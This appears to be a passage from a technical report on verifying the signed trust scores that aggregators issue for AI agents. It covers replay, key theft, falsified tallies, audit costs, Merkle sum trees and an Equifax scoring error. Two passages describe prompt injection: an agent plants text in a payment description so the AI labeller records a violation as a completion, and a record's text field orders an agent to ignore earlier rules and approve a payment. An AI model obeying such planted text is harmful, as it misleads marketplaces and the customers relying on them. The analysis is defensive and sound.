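| Parameters | 2 points per violation, result rounded to one decimal place | Run the program with the same settings |
| Score | 74 | Compare it with the recomputed result |
| Times | Computed at 09:10, expires at 10:10 | Reject an old score |
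| Sequence | Record 58, with the hash of record 57 | Detect a missing or superseded record |
| Signature | Covers every field above | Hold the aggregator to all of them |

The signature still does not prove that the aggregator ran this program on these events, because the aggregator could have put 84 in the same record. But anyone with the log and the program could then rerun the formula and show that the aggregator had signed a false statement. This check would not work on a ReputationSnapshot that contained only the number 84, because the aggregator's operator could always claim that it had used different events or weights.

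The event range and exclusions can change the score even when the arithmetic is correct. If all ten violations occurred in the first 300 tasks, a score computed from entry 301 onward would include no penalty. Excluding three violations as duplicates would raise the score to 80.3, the same as if the operator had suppressed them. A count of exclusions would not reveal this, so the record has to identify each excluded entry and give the reason for excluding it.

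The rounding rule prevents false alarms. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so the order of a sum can affect its last digit. In double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them from right to left gives 0.6. The aggregator and the checker can therefore both use the right weights and still produce different canonical records. Rounding to one decimal place removes nearly all such differences, though two results very close to a rounding boundary could still round differently. Calculating in whole numbers avoids the problem.

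These fields help only if someone compares them with the evidence, and software can easily omit the comparison. Zhou's system issues signed receipts that repeat details from an audit log, such as which tool an agent requested and whether the system allowed it. Zhou tested the verifier on one sound receipt and 12 faulty cases, all with valid signatures. The verifier wrongly accepted five faulty cases, in which the receipt's decision, tool, reason, rule or time contradicted the log entry it named. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the verifier handled all 13 cases correctly.

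A verifier for trust scores could make the same mistake. It might check that the signature is valid and the checkpoint genuine, then accept a record listing seven violations when the log under that checkpoint has ten. Zhou had the signing key and created the contradictions deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could forge a receipt. But an aggregator also has its own signing key, so Zhou's setup is the relevant case for a relying party that doubts the aggregator.

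The checker also needs access to the events and the code. If the log is private, an outsider can't rerun the formula. In a dispute, however, a court or an agreed auditor could demand the log and compare it with the root hash.

### Old scores that still verify

A signature on a score remains valid after the score is out of date. Suppose an agent has a score of 81 in the morning and commits a violation at noon that lowers the score to about 79. The agent's operator can still present the morning's signed record in the afternoon, since the score was correct when the aggregator signed it.

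An expiry time limits this kind of replay. The signature has to cover the score and the times together, or the operator could attach a new date to an old score. ReputationSnapshot signs them together, but version 1.0 of the format had no expiry field, and verifiers still accept version 1.0 snapshots without checking their age. An old one with a good score therefore stays usable indefinitely unless the marketplace sets its own limit.

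Hood recommends stricter limits on the age of a score for riskier actions. A relying party might accept a score up to 24 hours old when an agent only reads information, five minutes old when it changes something outside its own system, and 30 seconds old when it makes a purchase. But Hood also lets issuers wait up to five minutes between updates for agents that make purchases. An issuer that waited the full five minutes would have an acceptable score available for only 30 seconds in every 300, or 10% of the time. Marketplaces would have to delay purchases or relax the limit.

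Signing is fast enough for frequent updates. Fernandez measured about 25 microseconds to create an Ed25519 signature on a laptop processor and 56 microseconds to verify one. Collecting new events and recomputing the score take much longer.

A recent computation can use old evidence. Hood measures a score's age from the moment of computation, so an aggregator could recompute the score every minute from last week's log and the score would always appear up to date. In the stronger record, the checkpoint has its own timestamp, so the marketplace can reject a score computed at 09:10 if the log it used ended the previous Tuesday.

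Expiry also does not stop an operator from choosing among records that are still valid. If the aggregator issued a score of 81 at 09:10 and 79 at 09:40, and each lasts an hour, the operator will present the first. The sequence number helps only if the marketplace knows that a later record exists. The marketplace would be safer fetching the latest score directly from the aggregator, but the aggregator then has to be online and learns which agents the marketplace is considering.

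An agent might also present another agent's score. Fernandez's protocol can prevent this by making the agent prove that it holds the private key for its identifier. The service sends a random challenge that is valid for 30 seconds, and the agent signs it together with details of its request. The marketplace must then check that the identifier matches the subject of the score.

### Changing and revoking keys

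An aggregator should replace its signing key from time to time, but scores signed with the old key may still be in use. Fernandez allows both keys to remain valid for up to seven days. Hood requires relying parties to accept scores signed with the old key until the scores are too old or the issuer revokes the key. Someone who examines a score months later will also need the old public key. The ANS log similarly keeps its historical keys available so that readers can check old checkpoints.

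Theft requires a faster response. Until the aggregator revokes a stolen key, the thief can issue scores whose signatures look the same as genuine ones. Expiry times do not help, because the thief sets those too and can sign a new record whenever the last one expires.

In Fernandez's protocol, a verifier that learns of an emergency revocation rejects everything signed with the stolen key, including records that the aggregator issued before the theft. If the verifier accepted scores dated before the theft, the thief could backdate new ones. Because the old signatures are rejected, the aggregator has to sign every agent's score again with a new key. For 170,000 agents, the signatures alone would take about four seconds at the speed Fernandez measured, but the aggregator must first make sure that the thief did not also alter its data.

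Revoking a key works only once verifiers learn of it. Hood suggests they keep a local copy of some issuers' key lists for an hour by default, to avoid downloading the list for every request. If a marketplace treated scoring keys the same way, a thief could use a stolen key there for up to an hour after it was revoked. Checking for revocation before each large purchase would close most of that gap, but the marketplace would then need a rule for when the key service is unavailable. Accepting scores during an outage would give a thief a reason to block the service, while rejecting them would let a technical failure stop honest trade.

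Revocation also can't undo a decision. If a marketplace admitted an agent on a forged score and the agent has already taken customers' money, the marketplace can only use the revocation to decide which past deals to investigate.

Recording every issued score in an append-only log would make that investigation easier. Hood suggests such logs as one defence against a compromised issuer. A witnessed checkpoint from before the theft can show that a particular score already existed, which the date inside the record cannot. If relying parties also refused any score without an inclusion proof, a thief would have to enter each forged score in the log, where the aggregator could find records that it never issued.

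## How a compromised aggregator can issue false scores

A log of issued scores helps an honest aggregator find the ones a thief signed. It helps much less if the aggregator itself is at fault. In that case the log holds every event unaltered, the signing key is genuine, nobody has revoked it, and the score is still false. There are several ways to get there:

- An insider changes a score, or the figures behind it, before the software signs it.
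- A thief copies the key and signs scores on another machine.
- Somebody alters the scoring code so that it misreads certain events.
- An operator bribes the company that runs the aggregator.
- Somebody manipulates the AI model that sorts events into completions, failures and violations.

A marketplace sees the same valid signature in all five cases, but some are easier for the aggregator's staff to discover than others. After a key theft, they can look for scores that their own systems never produced. Altered code is harder to notice because it also produces the aggregator's internal records, so they match the published scores. After a bribe, management has a reason to falsify the internal records too, so an internal investigation proves little.

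### One false score with two possible causes

In the worked example, a compromised aggregator that skips three of the ten logged violations will publish 80.3, the same score an honest aggregator would publish if the operator had kept three violations out of the log.

Rerunning the formula on the log gives 80.3 if the operator suppressed the violations and 74 if the aggregator skipped them. Recomputation therefore can't detect violations that never reached the log, and capturing events more completely doesn't show whether the aggregator counted them. If the agent later cheats a customer, the operator and the aggregator may each blame the other, and checking the log under the signed checkpoint shows which of them left the violations out.

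A log that operators cannot censor also makes the aggregator a more attractive target for bribery, because operators can no longer hide their violations by deleting them.

### Seven falsifications of the worked example

The true record has 940 completions, 50 failures and 10 violations, which gives a score of 74, below the 80 that the marketplace requires. The table applies when the aggregator signs the detailed record described earlier, which contains the log checkpoint, event range, exclusions, totals and penalty.

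| What the aggregator does | Score | What gives it away | Who can notice, and what they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out 3 violations | 94.3 − 14 = 80.3 | Totals that don't add up to the event range, or violations on the list of exclusions | Anyone with the signed record, or a service with the receipt for an excluded violation |
| Counts 3 violations as failures | 94 − 14 = 80 | Seven violations in the totals and ten in the log | Anyone with the whole log, or with proof of eight violations |
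| Deducts 1 point per violation instead of 2 | 94 − 10 = 84 | A penalty that differs from the published one, or arithmetic that fails | Anyone with the signed record and the published formula |
| Stops at event 600, after 565 completions and 1 violation | 94.2 − 2 = 92.2 | An event range or checkpoint that ends early | Anyone with the signed record and a recent checkpoint |
| Invents a number | 88, for example | A score that doesn't follow from the totals | Anyone with the signed record |
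| Gives readers different scores | 74 and 84 | Two scores for the same checkpoint and formula | Anyone with both signed records |
| Counts 4 of a rival's failures as violations | 78 instead of 86 | Nine violations in the totals and five in the log | The rival's operator, with the signed record and the whole log |

If the aggregator signs only a number, as with ReputationSnapshot, it leaves almost none of these traces, because it can claim to have used different events or weights.

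**Omission.** The log in the example has 1,003 entries, three of them duplicates, so the totals should cover 1,000 events. If an aggregator drops three violations, its signed totals cover only 997, and a reader can catch this by adding up the figures in the record. A more careful aggregator would add the three violations to the list of duplicates. The totals would then add up, but the three entries would be on the list. A shop that reported one of them could look up its entry number there and show that the entry it supposedly duplicates is a different event.

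**Relabelling.** Here the totals are 940, 53 and 7, which add up to 1,000, and nothing in the signed record looks wrong. A shop that reported one violation can't tell whether the aggregator counted it, because its report could be one of the seven. To prove that seven is too low, eight services that each reported a violation would have to pool their receipts. Otherwise, someone has to recount the log.

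A compromised aggregator can apply a one-point penalty instead of the correct two points. If it puts the one-point penalty in the record, anyone who knows the published formula will see the change. If it records two points but still signs a score of 84, the record will be inconsistent. To hide the change, the aggregator must also falsify the totals.

**An early cutoff** produces the largest gain in the table, and the aggregator can achieve it without signing a false statement. The agent did have a score of 92.2 after 600 events. It broke policy once in those 600 tasks and nine times in the next 400, so the cutoff hides a sharp decline. Any cutoff also helps the score under the worked formula, because the penalty depends on the number of violations, not their rate. If the ten violations had been spread evenly, the first 600 tasks would have contained six, and the score would have been 94 −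 12 = 82, still enough to get in.

If the aggregator cites the latest checkpoint in a record that covers only the first 600 events, anyone who reads the range can see the cutoff. But if it cites an old checkpoint from when the log had only 600 events, the record looks complete. The reader then needs a newer checkpoint, from the log or a witness, to see how much the log has grown.

**An invented number.** An aggregator that signs a score of 88 without computing it also needs totals that match, such as 940 completions, 57 failures and 3 violations. These totals have the same effect as relabelling seven violations as failures. This is easier to disprove than the modest version, because proof of four violations is enough. The further the aggregator moves a score this way, the fewer witnesses are needed to contradict it.

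The aggregator could sign different scores for different readers, such as 84 for the marketplace and 74 for an auditor. Both records verify, and the auditor finds that its score matches the log. As with a split view of the log, readers can detect this only by comparing what they received. The comparison proves fraud only if both records name the same checkpoint and formula. Otherwise, the aggregator can claim that new events arrived between the two requests or that it had corrected a mistake. An auditor that identifies itself when it asks for scores is a poor check, because the aggregator can send it the correct score and send false ones to other readers.

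A compromised aggregator can lower a rival agent's score by counting some of its failures as violations. Suppose the rival has 960 completions, 35 failures and 5 violations, for a score of 96 − 10 = 86. Each relabelled failure lowers the score by two points. Relabelling three would leave the score at 80, which is still enough for admission, so the aggregator relabels four and publishes 78.

Unlike the operator of an agent with an inflated score, the rival's operator has good reason to complain, but it has to see the score first. If the marketplace gets scores directly from the aggregator, the operator may learn only that the marketplace refused its agent. The operator also needs more evidence than critics of an inflated score do. A critic can disprove a count of seven violations by producing eight. But if the aggregator reports nine violations when there were only five, producing those five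 isn't enough, because four more could be elsewhere in the log. The operator has to produce the whole log, with a checkpoint that confirms nothing is missing.

### When an AI model labels the events

To apply the worked formula, someone must know which events are violations. Some events, such as a call to a forbidden tool, are easy to classify, but others require judgement. For example, an entry may show that an agent emailed a contract to an outside lawyer, and whether this broke the client's policy depends on the policy, the contract and the lawyer. An aggregator with millions of such events will probably use an AI model to classify them.

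Halborn, a blockchain security company, describes reputation services that use language models to judge agents' work. It warns of "prompt injection reputation laundering", in which an attacker plants instructions in a task log so that harmful actions are recorded as good work. Halborn describes an attack that rewrites the log, but an attacker could get the same result from an append-only log by manipulating the model that reads it. For example, an agent could write in a payment's description that a compliance officer had reviewed the payment and that evaluators should treat it as a routine completion. If the model followed that instruction, it would mislabel the payment even though the event was authentic and the scoring program was unaltered.

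This attack leaves better evidence than a bribe does, because the planted text stays in the log, where an investigator who suspects the labels can read it. But the investigator needs the full text of the events, and many logs hold only hashes of it for privacy.

Small labelling errors have large effects on a score that depends mostly on violations. If a model mislabels three of the ten violations as failures, the agent's score reaches 80 and the marketplace admits it, even without an attack. If the model instead mislabels 1% of the 990 other events as violations, it adds about ten violations and the score falls to about 53.

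A dishonest aggregator can also relabel events and blame the changes on the model, since the model makes ordinary mistakes anyway. Three relabelled events are only 0.3% of the log. Rerunning the model may not show whether it made the mistakes, because the same model can give different answers on different runs, and its developer may have withdrawn that version by then. The case against the aggregator would be stronger if the mistakes consistently favoured operators that pay it.

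### How one false score spreads

A false score from an aggregator affects every relying party that uses it, while a shop's false report of an event corrupts only one entry in one agent's log.

If 50 marketplaces judge an agent separately and each has a 5% chance of wrongly admitting it, an average of 2.5 will do so. If all 50 instead rely on one aggregator with a 5% chance of issuing a false score for that agent, the average is still 2.5, but there is a 95% chance that none of them wrongly admits it and a 5% chance that all of them do. Relying on one aggregator also means that an operator has to bribe only one company instead of 50.

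False scores are more dangerous when decisions are automatic, because no person looks at the score before the money moves. In an example from the ANS project's *Trust Index Spec*, a payment agent asks a scoring provider about an agent that has sent it an invoice. The provider returns a signed answer that gives the invoicing agent 95 for identity and 12 for solvency, and the payment agent refuses to wire $50,000 because of the low solvency score. If the provider had signed 92 instead of 12, the signature would be just as valid, and the payment agent would no longer have that reason to refuse.

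Kroehl gives an example of a signed authorization that requires an agent to deal only with counterparties that have a trust score of at least 60. It also limits the value of each transaction and allows the agent 20 actions an hour, only between 8:00 and 20:00. These limits apply whatever the score is, so they cap how much the agent can lose if the score is false. They don't limit how many other agents rely on the same score.

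Halborn adds that smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, can use reputation scores to set borrowing limits. An agent with a false score could take out a loan within seconds, and the transaction would be irreversible by the time anyone reviewed the score.

#### Scores that feed other scores

A false score can also become an input to another calculation. Kroehl's paper proposes a public test of whether enough independent organisations have adopted a set of admission rules. An organisation counts only if its trust score reaches a minimum and it passes a filter for fake identities. In the planned live version, at least 101 organisations from at least four separate clusters must qualify, and none may hold more than 10% of the voting weight.

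Kroehl aims to avoid what he calls the oracle problem, which is that a measurement is only as trustworthy as whoever makes it. His solution is to publish all the data so that anyone can repeat the test. However, one organisation runs MolTrust's registry, which computes the trust scores. If the registry gave false scores to some of the organisations, everyone who repeated the test on the published data would get the same wrong result. To catch the error, they would have to recompute the scores as well.

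The design allows 31 days for objections, but an objection counts only if the objector passes the same filter for fake identities. Whoever controls the filter can therefore influence who may object. Kroehl presents the test as a demonstration, and parts of the live version do not exist yet.

A few false violations against one agent could also lower the scores of all of a company's agents, because Courtney and colleagues allow a scoring provider to combine the behaviour of all agents registered under one legal entity identifier, a standard code for an organisation. Combining their behaviour stops a company from escaping a bad record by registering a new agent.

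Correcting the original score doesn't correct the scores that depended on it. The aggregator has to identify the later calculations that used the false score, rerun them in order and notify everyone who acted on their results. Few score formats record enough information to do this.

### What published threat analyses cover

Several designers have analysed threats to agent trust systems, but they focus mostly on outsiders who impersonate the scoring authority or tamper with its messages, and much less on an authority that lies.

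A common starting point is MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an agent system into seven layers, including the AI model, data handling, deployment, monitoring and the wider ecosystem of agents, and analysts look for threats in each. *The Trust Fabric* (2025), a design for a decentralized network of agents, includes "trust score manipulation" in its MAESTRO table. It places the threat in the evaluation and monitoring layer and the ecosystem layer, and marks data handling and deployment as unaffected. This is too narrow, because relabeling events at the aggregator affects data handling, and altered scoring code installed by its staff affects deployment.

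*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the original ANS proposal, used MAESTRO to consider a compromised agent registry. It proposes checks on registrations, signed responses and access controls on the database. These keep intruders out, but they don't stop a dishonest registry, which runs the checks and signs the responses itself.

The ANS project later repeated the threat analysis for the current version of the protocol. The first eight threats Courtney and colleagues report from it are agent impersonation, poisoned registry data, message interception, denial of service, log tampering, a compromised registration authority, compromised developer software, and a single company running both the registration authority and the log. These eight do not include a scoring provider that signs false scores.

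Courtney and colleagues also write that the other components can detect the compromise of any single component, except when the registration authority and the log operator collude. Their supporting table covers the registration authority, the log, the event stream and the monitoring service, but not scoring providers, so the assurance doesn't extend to them. Scoring providers are left out partly because the draft deals with identity and leaves scoring to the companion specification. But a reader who saw the claim about single components and then relied on an ANS-based score could easily overestimate the protection.

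The draft also describes how a compromised event stream can delay or suppress events, though it cannot forge them. An honest scoring provider that reads only the stream could therefore miss recent revocations and sign an outdated score. To detect this, it would need to compare the stream with the log itself.

Trusted Shops' *Threat Model* covers a protocol through which AI agents ask a central authority whether an online shop is trustworthy, so the party being assessed is the shop, not the agent. One of the nine threats it lists is "authority corruption", in which the authority vouches for bad shops or withdraws its approval from good ones, either because an attacker has compromised or bribed it or because it is acting in bad faith.

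Trusted Shops rates the threat of a corrupt authority as low in severity and the threat of someone impersonating the authority as high. These ratings make sense if they mostly reflect how likely the company thinks each attack is, but they make little sense as a measure of damage, since a corrupt authority can do everything an impostor can and its signatures are genuine. The company also has an obvious interest in how people see the risk of a corrupt authority.

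Its main safeguard is that the authority signs every response and so cannot later deny issuing it. The signatures would help prove that the authority had given two readers different answers, but not that an answer was false. A public log of responses is planned but not yet available; outsiders could search it for sudden upgrades or mass withdrawals. The document leaves oversight of the authority out of scope.

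Trusted Shops also warns that a compromised authority could put instructions in a text field, such as an order to ignore earlier rules and approve the payment. If the relying party's agent passes the whole record to its AI model, the instructions might work even when the score is low. The document recommends fixed data types and few free-text fields. An aggregator's list of exclusions, with a written reason for each, would carry the risk of such instructions.

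Halborn lists corrupted data and bribery among the ways to make a reputation service give false scores, and warns that one compromised agent can affect several contracts. Its post suggests that security companies take the threat seriously, but it is weak evidence of how common the threat is, because it contains no figures and ends with an advertisement for Halborn's own audits.

Neither Trusted Shops nor Halborn cites a confirmed case of an aggregator issuing false scores for agents. The manipulation that Xiong and colleagues documented on ERC-8004 came from fake reviewers. The absence of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because these services are new and an outsider who receives only a signed score has little chance of detecting that it is false.

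An aggregator that took money for high scores based on ERC-8004 feedback could also explain them by saying that it did not filter reviews. ERC-8004 publishes raw feedback and lets others compute scores from it. On Base, an aggregator that removed suspicious reviews would have none left to score for most rated agents, while one that kept them could publish high scores for many of the same agents.

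### Equifax's wrong credit scores in 2022

Correct records can still produce wrong scores, as happened at Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The CFPB (2025), the US regulator for consumer finance, found that some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one. This affected inputs that depend on time, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card payment. Equifax fed the wrong inputs into scoring formulas, including FICO's, and sold the results to lenders.

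According to the CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), the cause of the error was "test code" that Equifax had put into a live scoring server. Equifax (2022) stated that the error did not affect the information in people's credit reports, so consumers who checked their reports would not have found it. If Equifax had signed each score, every signature would still have verified, because the scores came from the company's own server.

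The error lasted about three weeks, ending on 6 April according to Equifax and 8 April according to the regulator. More than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax publicly reported fewer than 300,000 shifts of 25 points or more. The 139,000 and 300,000 figures are compatible if Equifax also counted increases. Money's *Credit Score Snafu* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that scores moved by more than 20 points in both directions.

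Estimates of the total vary more. Fortune (2022) cited the same newspaper's report of inaccurate scores for millions of consumers. Equifax replied that most scores had not changed and that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. The regulator concluded that thousands may have been offered worse terms.

The error spread the way a false trust score would. Lenders including JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally reportedly received wrong scores. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2022) cites press reports that 18% of applicants at one large bank had incorrect scores, with an average error of eight points. Equifax also sold some of the wrong inputs directly, and the CFPB noted that scores other companies based on them may have been wrong too.

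Lenders had already made many of their decisions before the corrections arrived. Equifax reportedly began to warn lenders in May, at least three weeks after it fixed the code. It sent them updated scores, and some lenders tried to reprice loans or invited rejected applicants to reapply. According to the senator's letter, Equifax had still not notified the affected consumers by early August.

Equifax also made a different kind of mistake that month, duplicating disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. Because the records themselves were wrong, even a correct formula would have produced a misleading score. Consumers could at least see the duplicate entries in their reports. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

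In January 2025, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million for the scoring error and several other violations, most of them related to how it handled disputes.

The Equifax case shows that a large, regulated company can send out wrong scores for weeks while its customers keep using them. Nobody has suggested that Equifax falsified scores on purpose, so the case can't be used to estimate how often aggregators lie. Deliberate falsification could be much harder to notice, because a bribed aggregator might need to change only one score, whereas Equifax's error changed hundreds of thousands.

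## The cost of checking a score against a large log

Someone usually has to recount the whole log to catch an aggregator that counted three violations as failures. An inclusion proof lets a shop confirm that its report is among ten million others by checking 24 hashes, and a log twice that size would add only one more. But confirming a score requires checking all ten million events, because any of them could be a miscounted violation, and the work doubles when the log does.

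### Recomputing a score from ten million events

A checker has to download the events, rebuild the Merkle tree to make sure they match the signed checkpoint, verify each event's signature and apply the formula. Download time depends on event size. *Agent Flight Recorder* stored 512 bytes per event. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, found an average of 5.93 KB per record in 42,752 records sampled from public certificate logs. An agent event that includes the full text of an email could easily be that long.

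| Step, for ten million events | 512 bytes each | 5.93 KB each |
|---|---|---|
| Data to download | 5.1 GB | 61 GB |
| Download at 100 megabits per second | 7 minutes | 81 minutes |
| Rebuilding the tree | 16 minutes | 16 minutes or more |
| Checking one signature per event | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Storage per month | $0.59 | $7 |

The time for the tree is based on the 10,500 events per second that Crosby and Wallach's prototype processed on one processor core in 2009, so a current computer should be faster. The time for signatures is based on the 56 microseconds that Fernandez measured on a laptop, and it doubles if two parties sign each event. The storage price is Amazon's rate of 11.5 cents per gigabyte for a managed database, as quoted in *Static Certificate Transparency*, a post by MerkleMap, a company that searches certificate logs. Applying the worked formula should take seconds,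 because each event only adds one to one of three counters.

A laptop could therefore finish the check in about half an hour with small events and about two hours with large ones. A marketplace could easily do that once, but not before every purchase, especially if it follows Hood's advice to accept only scores less than 30 seconds old.

When many agents share a log, checking one agent's score takes as large a download as checking them all. Suppose an agent has 1,000 of the ten million events. Those events take up half a megabyte, but the log operator could leave some of them out of a search, so a careful checker has to download all 5.1 GB. An auditor can use the same download to score every agent in the log, but a shop that cares about one agent downloads 10,000 times as much data as it needs.

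### Starting from the last check

After one full check, a checker can save the size of the log, the three totals and at most 24 hashes from the right-hand edge of the tree, which take up less than a kilobyte. If the log grows by 10,000 events overnight, the checker downloads about 5 MB, verifies the new signatures in roughly half a second and adds the events to its totals. It then computes the new root from the saved hashes and the new events. If that root matches the new checkpoint, nobody has changed the first ten million events.

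How much saved totals help a checker depends on the score's formula. If the aggregator changes the penalty for a violation, the checker can apply the new penalty to its totals, but if the definition of a violation changes, it has to read every event again. KYA's rogue score covers only the last 24 hours, so a checker also has to keep the events from that period to know which ones to drop. When someone reverses an old event after a dispute, the checker has to look up that event to know which total to correct.

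Saved totals also preserve mistakes. If the checker misread three violations on the first pass, it will not reread them in later checks, so the total stays wrong even though every new root matches.

A newcomer without saved totals can either read the log from the beginning or accept somebody else's totals. A consistency proof can't verify those totals, because it shows only that the old events are unchanged. Kroehl faces the same problem in MolTrust's design, where a late joiner has to trust the recent reference point it starts from. The design leaves open how to limit that trust and who should supply the reference point.

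At ten million events, the newcomer should read the whole log, which takes half an hour. For much larger logs, this takes too long. MerkleMap puts the certificate logs of Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, at 14 to 20 TB a year. Downloading one year of them at 100 megabits per second would take about two to three weeks. A newcomer to a log of that size could ask several unrelated auditors for their totals at the same checkpoint, and read the log itself only if the totals differ.

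### Checking a random sample

Auditors often save work by sampling. Suppose the aggregator publishes a label for every entry (completed, failed, violation or excluded), and an auditor draws entries at random and compares each label with the event. The aggregator must publish the labels before it learns which entries the auditor will draw, or it could label only those correctly. If the log has N entries, k of them have false labels and the auditor draws n different entries, the chance of missing every false label is:

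P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^k

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n entries from N. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false label, the auditor needs this many draws:

| Entries in the log | False labels | Draws needed | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 631 | 63% |
| 10 million | 3 | 6.3 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 29,900 | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 299 | 0.003% |

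Sampling is very efficient when 1% of the labels are false, but it is nearly useless against three omissions. To have a good chance of finding one, the auditor has to read almost two-thirds of the log, however long it is. A sample of 299 entries from the ten-million-entry log would find one of the three only about once in 11,000 attempts.

Three omissions matter because the worked formula deducts two points for each violation, regardless of how many tasks the agent has done. If it deducted two points for each violation per 1,000 tasks, the agent with 1,000 tasks would still score 74. But an aggregator would have to hide 30,000 violations to add six points to the score of an agent with ten million tasks, and about 1,000 draws would probably expose it. A formula based on rates is therefore much easier to audit by sampling. However, a few serious violations would barely affect a busy agent's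 score, which a bank may find unacceptable.

The auditor can also search the entries most likely to be mislabelled. If the aggregator labelled three of the ten violations as failures, the log of 1,000 entries has 53 entries labelled as failures, and the auditor is certain to find the three by reading all 53. But an aggregator designed to evade this search will label the three violations as completions instead, so the auditor has to search 943 entries.

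Several relying parties can share the work. If 100 marketplaces each draw ten entries from the log of 1,000, they also have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, provided that whoever finds it tells the others.

### Merkle sum trees

Cryptocurrency exchanges are similarly tempted to leave entries out, because an exchange looks more solvent if its accounts omit some of the coins it owes customers. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026) describes a remedy that Maxwell and Todd designed, a Merkle tree in which every node also stores a total. The leaves hold customers' balances, and the root holds the total the exchange says it owes.

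Crosby and Wallach's violation counts work in much the same way, but here the aggregator would build the tree from its own labels, with a 1 for each violation and a 0 for everything else. In a log of eight events where events 3 and 6 are violations, the counts would be:

| Level | Violations beneath each node |
|---|---|
| Leaves, events 1 to 8 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Pairs | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Fours | 1, 1 |
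| Root | 2 |

The aggregator signs the root with its total of 2. The shop that reported event 3 asks for the nodes beside its path, along with their counts, and works upwards:

1. Its own leaf has a count of 1.
2. Event 4 has a count of 0, so the pair has 1.
3. The pair for events 1 and 2 has 0, so the first four events have 1.
4. The last four events have 1, so the root must have 2.

The shop also checks the hashes, as in any inclusion proof. If everything matches, the aggregator counted the shop's report. To publish a total of 1, the aggregator would have to put a 0 on event 3 or event 6, and the shop that reported that event would see the 0 when it checked.

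With a sum tree, a single shop can prove the total false by showing its receipt for a violation and the leaf that records that violation as 0. Without the tree, eight shops had to pool their receipts to disprove a signed total of seven violations. The shop's check takes about a kilobyte of data, even in a log of ten million events.

The tree needs two safeguards. No count may be negative, since the aggregator could otherwise cancel a violation with a leaf of −1. Each parent's hash must also cover both of the counts below it, not just their sum. Otherwise, the aggregator could sign a total of 1, tell the shop behind event 3 that the second half of the tree has no violations, and tell the shop behind event 6 that the first half has none, and both shops' sums would match the signed total.

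If each shop checks its own event with probability q, independently of the others, an aggregator that hides three violations is caught with probability 1 − (1 − q)³. That probability is 27% if 10% of shops check and 95% if 63% do. The required share is the same as for sampling, but the work is far smaller because nobody downloads the log or checks other shops' events. However, an aggregator may learn which shops never check and hide only their reports.

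#### Invented successes

An exchange gains nothing by inventing debts, so its customers only need to check for missing ones. But an aggregator can also gain by inventing completed tasks. A sum tree doesn't prevent this, because no shop reported the invented task and so none will dispute its leaf. Each completion therefore needs a signed receipt from the counterparty, and someone has to check that the receipts exist.

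Sampling works well for checking completed tasks. In the worked example, an aggregator that hid two violations would have to invent 452 completed tasks to reach a score of 80. Those would make up about a third of the 1,392 completions, so an auditor who asked for the receipts for eight random completions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Checking violations with sum trees and completions with samples would therefore catch most easy falsifications, but not an invented task that a colluding counterparty had signed as completed.

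#### Privacy

In the example above, the shop behind event 3 also learns from its proof that event 4 was not a violation and that one of the last four events was. This tells the shop something about other companies' dealings with the agent, just as an exchange's proofs tell a customer something about other customers' balances.

*LPOR* (2026) describes a simpler check that requires more disclosure. An exchange publishes every balance next to a hash that stands for the customer, so anyone can add up the whole list and each customer can look for their own line. An aggregator could similarly publish a hash and a label for each event. At 33 bytes per event, a list of ten million would take up 330 MB, compared with 5.1 GB for the events themselves.

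Other designs disclose less. *TAP* (2022), a design for data services, describes trees of commitments, which are encrypted-looking values that anyone can add up without learning the numbers they stand for. A separate proof shows that none of those numbers is negative. Binance, a large exchange, uses an ordinary Merkle tree with a zero-knowledge proof of the total. The proof reportedly takes a 32-core machine about a minute for every 700 users.

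### Getting the same score twice

Recomputation requires the events, the weights and a program that gives the same answer every time. Any of the three can be missing.

Events can disappear along with the log that held them. Li and colleagues found that 19 of the 88 public certificate logs they listed in October 2018 had stopped running. An old certificate log matters less each year because certificates expire. But the worked formula counts a violation permanently, and a newcomer can't check a violation if the log that held it no longer exists.

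ANS lets Trust Index providers keep their weights secret. If a provider does so, an outsider can count the violations but can't work out how much they should lower the score.

The third requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software that runs agents and rebuilds their state from an append-only log. Its rules for repeatable code would also suit a scoring program. The code may not read the clock, draw random numbers, fetch outside data except through recorded channels, or depend on values left over from an earlier run. A score can depend on today's date if the date is a recorded input. ActiveGraph doesn't prevent programmers from breaking these rules, but its strict mode reruns the code and stops at the first event that comes out differently.

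*Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) then tested how far such claims hold. In what Nakajima calls the trivial case, a program that follows the rules and reads a fixed list of events in a fixed order always reaches the same result. Running the agent again may produce a different log, because two parts of the software can react to the same event and the later one overwrites the earlier one's result. A checker should therefore reproduce only the calculation over the logged events and never try to reproduce the agent's behaviour.

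Nakajima also tested all 317,296 possible cut points in 5,540 public logs from ActiveGraph. Rebuilding the state from the events before the cut worked at every point. However, 36,251 of the cuts, or about 11%, fell after the agent had sent a request to an AI model and before any answer was recorded. The same problem arises at a trust score's cutoff. If the last entry shows that an agent sent a payment, and the outcome isn't in the log yet, two honest checkers could count it differently, as completed, failed or neither. The formula therefore has to specify how to count a payment with no recorded outcome.

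The order of events can also affect a score. The worked formula only counts events, so it gives 74 in any order. KYA's trust counter drops after a violation and recovers over time, so its value depends on when each event happened. Entry numbers give the order within one log, but an aggregator that combines several logs needs a published rule for merging them.

The tests cover only ActiveGraph and related software, which Nakajima develops. They check particular logs and generated cases but don't prove the general claim. The basic result about fixed logs still holds because it follows from the definition of such a program. The 11% figure could be quite different for other agents.

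#### Events labelled by an AI model

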